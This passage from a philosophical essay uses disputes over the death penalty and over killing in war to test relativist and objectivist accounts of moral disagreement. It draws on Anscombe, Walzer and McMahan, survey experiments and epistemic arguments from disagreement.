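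For *Public Opinion and Capital Punishment*, Ellsworth and Ross (1983) surveyed 500 residents of Northern California, with a response rate of 96 per cent. They found that 58.8 per cent supported the death penalty, 30.8 per cent opposed it and 10.4 per cent were undecided. Most respondents knew little about how it worked, and they generally said they would not change their minds if they turned out to be wrong about deterrence. They also tended to endorse every argument on their own side, which suggests that many had reached a position first and found reasons for it afterwards.

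People sometimes misjudge what would change their minds, but a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper points the same way. They gave 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one finding that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Each group thought the study that supported its view was better, and both said afterwards that they were surer of their original view. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock later repeated the experiment with a much larger sample and did not find that people became surer of their original views, so evidence probably does move people a little.

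Van den Haag's support for capital punishment, for example, depends only partly on the facts about deterrence. He thinks that executions deter some murderers, but he would keep the death penalty as retribution even if it deterred nobody. But he would favour abolition if somebody showed that executions increased the number of murders, because he cares more about the additional victims than about punishing the guilty.

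Survey answers about capital punishment also depend on the alternatives offered. According to *The Misperception of Public Opinion Toward Capital Punishment*, majority support disappears when respondents can instead choose life imprisonment without parole combined with payments to the victim's family. But a person can prefer prison to execution without thinking that executions are wrong.

In October 2025 Gallup found that 52 per cent of Americans favoured the death penalty for murder. In December 2024 the United Nations General Assembly voted by 130 to 32, with 22 abstentions, for a worldwide moratorium on executions. Among the philosophers who answered the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 75 per cent considered capital punishment impermissible and about 18 per cent permissible.

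### What each side may infer

The studies suggest that agreement about deterrence would change some minds but leave a large disagreement about what murderers deserve. A relativist needs a more radical disagreement, one that would survive good reasoning as well as full information. The Californians who endorsed every argument on their own side were not reasoning well, and an objectivist can say that better reasoning might lead them to agree. The disagreement between van den Haag and Reiman is harder to explain this way, because both knew the evidence and had carefully considered the other side's arguments.

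An objectivist will infer that at least one side is mistaken, and should then explain how so many people could be wrong. Beccaria anticipated this demand when he considered the objection that almost every nation had punished some crimes with death. He answered that custom has no force against truth, that human history is "an immense sea of errors", and that human sacrifice had once been almost as common. A widespread practice can indeed be wrong, but supporters of the death penalty can make the same point about opposition to it. Van den Haag thinks that Western Europeans rejected the death penalty probably because totalitarian governments had abused it, which would explain their opinion without making it correct. One must know whether executions are wrong before one can know which side is mistaken.

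An objectivist might try to settle the dispute by citing philosophers, who have thought about the question more than most people and mostly oppose executions. Their opinion is some evidence, but almost one in five disagrees with the majority, and a relativist can reply that the agreement may reflect other attitudes philosophers tend to share.

A relativist has to decide whose standards apply, which is awkward when the two sides live in the same country. One kind of relativist holds that an execution is wrong whenever a society's fundamental standards forbid it. If American standards settle the question, roughly half of Americans are mistaken about their own code, and this relativist agrees with the objectivist that one side has made an error. If American standards don't settle it, both sides are mistaken to think that their society's code supports them. Only a relativist who applies the standards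 of each person, or of smaller groups, can say that both the opponent and the supporter are right.

Sodoma (2021), in *Moral Relativism, Metalinguistic Negotiation, and the Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, describes a dilemma for relativists, who believe that different moral systems conflict but are, in some sense, on a par. If the two sides really disagree, it seems that one of them must be mistaken, so their systems are not on a par. If they do not really disagree, their systems do not seem to conflict. Some relativists deny that the two sides really disagree, and others call the disagreement faultless, like one about whether liquorice is tasty. Sodoma objects that moral disagreements, unlike disagreements about liquorice, give people a reason to reconsider their views.

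Sodoma solves this by treating moral disputes between members of different communities as metalinguistic negotiations. A citizen of a country that has abolished the death penalty and a citizen of one that retains it might each speak truly by their own community's standards in arguing about whether executions are wrong. They would still disagree about which standards to use, and each could learn something from the other's reasons. A relativist can therefore describe the dispute as more than a difference in taste.

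The solution protects relativism from an objection but gives no evidence that relativism is true. Plunkett and Sundell insist that the mere fact that people disagree when they use moral words shows nothing about what those words mean. An objectivist and a relativist can both accept that the two citizens are negotiating which standards to use, and still disagree about whether one set of standards is correct.

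## Killing in war: one rule against killing the innocent, several accounts of who is innocent

Van den Haag and Reiman disagreed about what a state may do to a guilty man. People agree more readily when the victim is innocent, and nearly everyone who argues about war accepts the rule that intentionally killing innocent people is murder. But they disagree about who is innocent in a war, so they apply the rule to different people.

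In 1956 the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe defended the rule in protest at Oxford University's proposal to give an honorary degree to Harry Truman, who as President had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In *Mr. Truman's Degree*, Anscombe (1956) argued that choosing to kill the innocent as a means to an end is "always murder". She granted that the bombs probably saved a huge number of lives, since the Allies would otherwise have invaded Japan to force an unconditional surrender. But she thought the Allies should never have insisted on unconditional surrender, and that saving lives did not stop the bombings from being murder.

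Anscombe refused to define "murder" as wrongful killing. She called that definition a "thought-stopping device", since nobody who accepted it could argue that a killing was wrong because it was murder. *Elizabeth Anscombe on Murder* (Stuchlik 2024) reconstructs her alternative from her published and unpublished papers. On her view, the central cases of murder are intentional killings of innocent people, so we can recognise them from the facts. Someone who thinks the lives saved justified the bombing of Hiroshima must then say that murder is sometimes justified.

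The rule against killing the innocent gives the objectivist a premise with more content than "Wrongful killing is wrong" only if "innocent" has a neutral definition too. If an innocent person is just someone whom it is wrong to kill, the rule is empty.

The rule covers intentional killing, and Anscombe did not think that every foreseen death was murder. Pilots who bomb munitions factories as carefully as they can will certainly kill some civilians. She did not call them murderers, though she thought that recklessness about the risks could make them murderers. A Dutch correspondent told her that the British had drowned hundreds of people in Zeeland by bombing the dykes to trap retreating German troops, and Anscombe thought the correspondent had a point. In cases like these, whether the attack was murder depends on whether it was necessary and how many people it endangered.

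### One soldier and one conscript

Even among intentional killings, the definition of "innocent" makes a great difference. Suppose that Eastland invades Westria without provocation and seizes its largest oil fields. During an assault on an army base, an Eastlandic soldier shoots a Westrian conscript who is firing back. (Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, two American political scientists, invented these countries for a survey.)

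In *Mr. Truman's Degree*, Anscombe says that "innocent" in war means "not harming" and has nothing to do with personal guilt. The innocent are those who are neither fighting nor supplying the fighters with the means to fight. Munitions workers are not innocent, but a farmer is, even if the troops eat his wheat. A conscript under arms counts as harming even while he sleeps, because of his role, but he becomes innocent if he surrenders. By this test the Westrian conscript is not innocent, so the rule against killing the innocent does not make his killer a murderer.

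That does not clear the Eastlandic soldier of murder. Anscombe thought soldiers need a special authority to kill, which comes from the state's task of protecting people or ending terrible injustices, and Eastland is doing neither. As Stuchlik reconstructs her theory, intentionally killing someone who is not innocent is also murder if the killer has no such authority and no other answer to the charge.

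In a later essay, *War and Murder*, she defined the word differently. According to Stuchlik, she held that people lose their innocence by engaging in an "objectively unjust proceeding", such as an unjust attack. The Westrian conscript is resisting an unjust attack, so by this test he is innocent and shooting him is a central case of murder. Stuchlik presents the two definitions as a single view, but they classify the conscript differently.

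The soldier might plead ignorance. In one of Anscombe's examples, a man pours his wife what he reasonably believes is gin, but it is petrol and kills her. He is not a murderer. But he did not know that he was doing anything dangerous, whereas the soldier knows that he is killing someone and is ignorant, at most, of the injustice of the war. We cannot infer from the gin example whether that kind of ignorance also excuses him.

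The American philosopher Michael Walzer reaches a different verdict. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) he defends the moral equality of soldiers, the principle that soldiers on both sides have the same right to kill one another if they obey the rules of war, whichever side is in the wrong. Walzer himself raises a difficulty for the principle, as *The Traditional Theory of the Just War* points out. A bank robber who shoots a guard reaching for a gun is guilty of murder and cannot plead self-defence, because he had no right to rob the bank. Walzer admits that aggressive war is also a crime, but denies that the soldiers who fight in it are like the robber. In *On Reciprocity and Practical Morality* (2019) he says that soldiers are not responsible for the injustice of a war, and that their leaders will usually have told them their cause is just. On his view the Eastlandic soldier did nothing wrong,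 and the Westrians should send him home after the war.

Jeff McMahan, the best-known critic of this principle, thinks the soldier is much more like the robber. On his view, a person who defends himself against an unjust attack keeps his right not to be killed, so it is wrong to shoot the conscript. People on McMahan's side are called revisionists, and those on Walzer's side are called traditionalists.

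McMahan separates acting wrongly from deserving blame. In *Extremism and Confusion in American Views about the Ethics of War* (McMahan 2019), he lists duress, blameless ignorance and diminished responsibility as excuses, and notes that their effects usually add up. If Eastland drafted the soldier at eighteen, threatened him with prison and lied to him about the war, the soldier may deserve little or no blame. McMahan would also keep the existing laws of war, which do not punish soldiers merely for fighting on the wrong side, partly because no impartial court exists to decide which side that is. McMahan and Walzer could therefore both let the soldier go home and still disagree about whether he wronged the conscript.

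| Account | Who loses protection in war | Is the conscript innocent? | The soldier who shoots him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anscombe in *Mr. Truman's Degree* | Anyone fighting or supplying the means to fight | No | Killed without authority, which can also be murder |
| Anscombe in *War and Murder* | Anyone engaged in an unjust proceeding | Yes | Committed murder |
| Walzer | Soldiers on both sides | No | Acted within his rights |
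| McMahan | People responsible for an unjust threat | Yes | Acted wrongly, perhaps with an excuse |

The accounts agree again if we change the victim. Suppose that after capturing the base, the soldier finds the conscript's six-year-old sister and shoots her. She is not harming anyone, has no part in any injustice, is not a soldier, and is not responsible for any threat, so she is innocent on every account in the table.

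### What Americans say about soldiers

In a survey experiment published in 2019, Sagan and Valentino tested whether ordinary people accept Walzer's principle. They randomly assigned about 750 American adults to read one of five invented news reports about an assault on an army base that killed 500 Westrian soldiers, so that any difference in the groups' answers would come from the differences between the reports. In some versions Eastland had started the war, and in others it was defending itself. Stanford News' *In a war perceived as just, many Americans excuse soldiers* describes the stories. The last column gives the share of readers who agreed that the soldiers who attacked the base "acted ethically".

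| Eastland's cause | Eastland's soldiers | Did soldiers massacre civilians? | "Acted ethically" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression | Volunteers | No | 22% |
| Self-defence | Volunteers | No | 62.8% |
| Aggression | Reluctant conscripts | No | 18.5% |
| Aggression | Volunteers | Yes | 16.5% |
| Self-defence | Volunteers | Yes | 34.4% |

If the readers had accepted Walzer's principle, the first two figures would have been about the same. Most readers instead judged the soldiers by their cause, as McMahan does, but far more harshly. After the war of aggression without a massacre, 56.9 per cent thought Westria would be justified in imprisoning the volunteers for their part in the attack, and 40.6 per cent in executing them. After the massacre in the defensive war, in which the soldiers killed 48 unarmed civilians, mostly wives and children of Westrian soldiers, only half thought prison was justified.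 Readers who supported the death penalty for murderers were twice as likely as other readers to say that these soldiers had acted ethically.

Walzer doubts that the survey measured what people think after reflection. A soldier can be within his rights and still be open to ethical criticism, so asking whether he "acted ethically" invites the answer "no". The invented reports also quote the UN Secretary-General condemning the aggressor, which leaves no doubt about which side is in the wrong, whereas real soldiers nearly always believe that their own cause is just. Walzer would ask Americans how an enemy should treat captured American soldiers before asking about the soldiers of other countries. During the Second World War, he heard nobody complain that a camp for German prisoners near his home town in Pennsylvania was too lenient, and he suspects that people had American prisoners in mind.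 Similarly, a British survey in 1941 found that three-quarters of people in places the Germans had not bombed wanted to bomb German cities, but only 45 per cent did in badly hit areas such as London.

McMahan objects that people who say drafted soldiers acted unethically may still think the soldiers had an excuse. About half as many readers would have executed the reluctant conscripts as the volunteers, which suggests that many made allowances for them. He also finds the answers confused. Only 60.3 per cent agreed that soldiers in a defensive war were justified in killing enemy troops who would otherwise have killed them. Taken literally, the rest appear to be pacifists, but the United States has nowhere near that many. When Sagan and Valentino surveyed another sample in 2018, 68 per cent agreed that in war "ethics just don't apply", although the first group had drawn sharp ethical distinctions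 between wars.

The 34.4 per cent figure is alarming, but it does not show that a third of Americans approve of massacring children. The question was about the soldiers who attacked the base, and McMahan notes that most of the army cannot have taken part in the massacre. Another commentary, *The Condemnation-Absolution Syndrome* (2019), warns against drawing broad conclusions from the survey until other researchers have repeated it.

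A relativist should therefore be careful about using these results. They show that many Americans reject Walzer's principle when they first consider it, but they don't show that those Americans hold a settled rule of their own. Much of the disagreement might disappear if people thought the questions through. The dispute between Walzer and McMahan, like the one between van den Haag and Reiman, is better evidence of radical disagreement.

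The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Alex Montgomery tested the rule about civilians more directly. They repeated an experiment by Sagan and Valentino about an imaginary war with Iran. According to UMass Amherst, that experiment had made people choose between killing civilians and continuing to lose American troops in a ground war. Carpenter and Montgomery also asked about the rule itself. OpenGlobalRights' *Americans to Trump* reports that about 80 per cent agreed that it is "always wrong" to target civilians, and about as many knew that it is a war crime. Of those who knew, 45 per cent still preferred to strike an Iranian city, compared with 72 per cent of those who did not know.

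Together these figures imply that about half of the respondents preferred the strike. Even if that half included everyone who disagreed that targeting civilians is always wrong, about three in ten of the whole sample must have called it always wrong and preferred the strike anyway. They may have thought the strike was wrong and still wanted it, or they may have made an exception when American lives were at stake. Either way, they did not dispute that the people in the city were innocent.

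### When people dispute whether there is a war

Sometimes people disagree about whether a killing belongs to a war at all. On 2 September 2025 the United States military destroyed a speedboat in the Caribbean, killing eleven people, according to Donald Trump. It was the first of many strikes on boats that the Trump administration said were carrying drugs. About a month later, the administration told Congress that the country was in a "non-international armed conflict" with drug cartels, and called the smugglers "unlawful combatants". In an armed conflict, soldiers may kill enemy fighters without warning. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, answered that drug smuggling is a matter for law enforcement, and that officials may intentionally kill a suspect only as a last resort against an imminent threat to life.

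Both sides can accept that soldiers may kill enemy fighters and that the police may not kill a suspect who threatens nobody. They disagree about which rule applies to the boats. Anscombe would allow a state to kill smugglers deliberately only if a court had condemned them, or if fighting them were the only way to stop what they were doing. No court had tried the people on the boats, so on her view the strikes could be legitimate only if smuggling drugs counted as harming in the way that fighting does. The administration argued that the drugs kill Americans. But drugs reach their victims through dealers and through the buyers' own choice to take them. A smuggler therefore seems further from the harm than a munitions worker, so the administration has the weaker case on her test.

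The first attack left two survivors in the water, and a second strike killed them. The law of war protects shipwrecked people, and the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* gives an order to fire on them as an example of one that is clearly illegal. The White House said the second strike was lawful and was meant to destroy the boat. But showing that the United States was at war would not be enough to justify killing helpless survivors.

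### Whether doubt spreads to the clear cases

A relativist may argue that the rule against killing the innocent cannot be true for everyone because people disagree about how it applies to conscripts or smugglers. This argument assumes that a claim cannot be true if people dispute its applications, but that assumption is false outside ethics. Historians have long disagreed about whether arsenic killed Napoleon, yet nobody infers from this that large doses of arsenic may be harmless.

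The relativist can reply that the historians merely lack evidence, whereas Walzer and McMahan can agree about everything the Eastlandic soldier did. But some scientific disputes are like this too. Biologists agree about how viruses reproduce and still disagree about whether they are alive. Despite this dispute, it is true that oak trees are alive and granite is not. It is also true that every living thing on Earth carries its genes in DNA or RNA, and we can know this without settling whether viruses are alive, because they do too.

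Anscombe faced a similar objection about wheat farmers and munitions workers, that she could not draw an exact line between people soldiers may attack and people they may not. She called this "a common and absurd argument against drawing any line", since some people are well to one side of the line wherever it falls. Her answer deals with borderline cases, so it does not settle the Westrian conscript's, which is contested. It does work for his sister, because she is on the protected side of both Walzer's line and McMahan's.

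This agreement does not independently confirm that the killing is wrong, because philosophers test their accounts of innocence against examples like the sister and discard any account that would allow a soldier to shoot her. The agreement does show that a person can doubt every one of the accounts without having any reason to doubt that the killing is wrong.

Some people have defined innocence so that the rule protects nobody. Anscombe recalls British wartime propaganda claiming that every civilian took part in the war, since even buying a postage stamp or cooking a meal helped the war effort. She wondered how children and old people fitted in. She also mentions Henry V, who massacred French civilians and said that the French were sinful and that God had sent him to punish them. Both views depend on doubtful factual claims, so they are poor examples of radical disagreement. But Westermarck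 found many peoples who praised the killing of harmless strangers without any such excuse. They would not all have agreed about the conscript's sister, so the objectivist cannot say that everyone has always found her case clear.

### Controversial beliefs and knowledge

Even if disagreement does not make a moral claim false, it may prevent people from knowing that the claim is true. Sarah McGrath argued for this in 2008. As Tersman sets it out, her argument runs:

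1. Your belief is not knowledge if another person denies it and you have no more reason to think that they are in error than that you are.
2. Many beliefs about hotly contested moral questions, such as the death penalty and eating meat, are like this.
3. So those beliefs are not knowledge.

If this is right, probably neither Walzer nor McMahan knows whether the Eastlandic soldier acted wrongly, and a reader who has studied both and sided with one may not know either.

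Some philosophers reject the first premise. They think people who have reasoned well may stay confident even when someone equally capable disagrees. They add that the premise may undermine itself, because capable philosophers deny it, and so by its own standard nobody knows it is true.

Other critics attack the second premise. To treat someone as your equal on moral questions, you must think they are about as likely as you are to get them right. Adam Elga pointed out in 2007 that people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions too, so each side already has grounds, given its own views, to think the other less reliable. This reply works badly for Walzer and McMahan, who agree about a great deal. It also makes dismissing people too easy, since the more someone disagrees with you, the less you would have to listen to them.

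The argument does not apply to the clear cases, because hardly anyone denies that parents should look after their children or that pain is bad. Error theorists do, but they are few, and McGrath suggests that being so outnumbered is itself a reason not to count them as equals. The same is true of people who think that the soldier may shoot the conscript's sister.

Other sceptics have looked for an argument with a wider reach. One version starts from the idea that a belief is knowledge only if the person could not easily have reached a false belief by the same method. Most of us learned our moral views from our families and schools, and people who learned theirs in the same way ended up with opposite views about war. If we could easily have grown up with a false view about soldiers, perhaps we could also have grown up with a false view about enemy children, as many people in Westermarck's survey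 would have done by our standards. This worry resembles McPherson's about accidental agreement. It is harder to dismiss than McGrath's argument, but Tersman notes that it depends on what counts as the same method and on how easily things could have gone otherwise, and nobody has defined these precisely in a way that makes the argument work. A person who has heard the foreigners' side and thought about it is arguably using a different method from someone who simply absorbs what the neighbours believe.

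William Tolhurst went further in 1987 by relying on merely possible disagreement. For any moral belief, he argued, we can imagine someone who shares all our non-moral beliefs, reasons as well as we do and believes the opposite. He concluded that no moral belief is justified if we understand moral beliefs as realist objectivists do. He thought their best reply was to claim a special ability to detect moral truth, which the imagined person lacks, but that they would then have to explain what this ability is.

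None of these arguments shows that there is no truth about the soldier. Two doctors may disagree about a patient so evenly that neither knows what disease he has, but he still has it. To infer a lack of truth from a lack of knowledge, the relativist or the error theorist needs a further premise, such as the one David Wiggins formulated in 1987, that a true claim "will under favourable circumstances command convergence". On that premise, if careful people in favourable circumstances never converged on an answer about the soldier, no answer would be true.

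Objectivists could reject that premise and say that some moral facts are beyond our reach. Few want to say this about all moral facts. Russ Shafer-Landau wrote that such a position would be coherent but have "about zero appeal", since a morality that nobody could know would be no use to anyone. But as Tersman explains, objectivists can hold that we can know some moral facts while remaining agnostic about others. They could say we know that the soldier must not kill the conscript's sister but may never know whether he wronged the conscript. That is reasonable for an objectivist, though a relativist can also say that some questions are hard to answer by the relevant standards.

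### One word and several rules

The relativist's best argument is that the two sides never shared a rule. When Walzer says that soldiers must not kill the innocent, he means people who are not fighting, while McMahan means people who bear no responsibility for an unjust threat. These are different rules, although the same sentence expresses both. Even if each man knows perfectly well what his own rule requires, "The soldier did nothing wrong" is true by Walzer's standards and false by McMahan's. On this view, they agree only on the sentence about killing the innocent, as people do when they agree that wrongful killing is wrong.

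The objectivist can reply that Walzer and McMahan argue as if they were talking about the same thing. Walzer accepts that the bank robber is a murderer and that aggression is a crime, and he tries to explain why soldiers are different rather than dismissing the robber as irrelevant to his rule. McMahan accepts that the laws of war should protect soldiers on both sides, and he tries to explain why they should even if one side is acting wrongly. They may define "innocent" differently, but each offers his definition as an answer to the question of whom soldiers may kill.

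A relativist can accommodate this disagreement. One way is to treat it as a negotiation over how to use the word "innocent", as some philosophers treat the dispute over whether executions are murder. But Walzer and McMahan could drop the word and still disagree about whether the soldier may shoot the conscript. A better way is to say that one man affirms and the other denies the same claim, and that its truth varies with the standards of whoever assesses it. The relativist must then give up the idea that the two men are talking about different rules, and needs another reason to think that neither is simply mistaken.

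The relativist also has to say where Walzer's and McMahan's standards differ. The two share many standards. Both would forbid the soldier to shoot the conscript's sister, and both think that blame depends on what a person could have known and done. If their deepest standards are the same, even a relativist must accept that one of them has misjudged what those standards imply. The relativist's account fits better where people start from different principles, as a modern pacifist and one of Westermarck's raiders do. But even those two can argue about a single killing as if only one of them could be right. Like Enoch's tests, this shows at most how people intend their moral claims.
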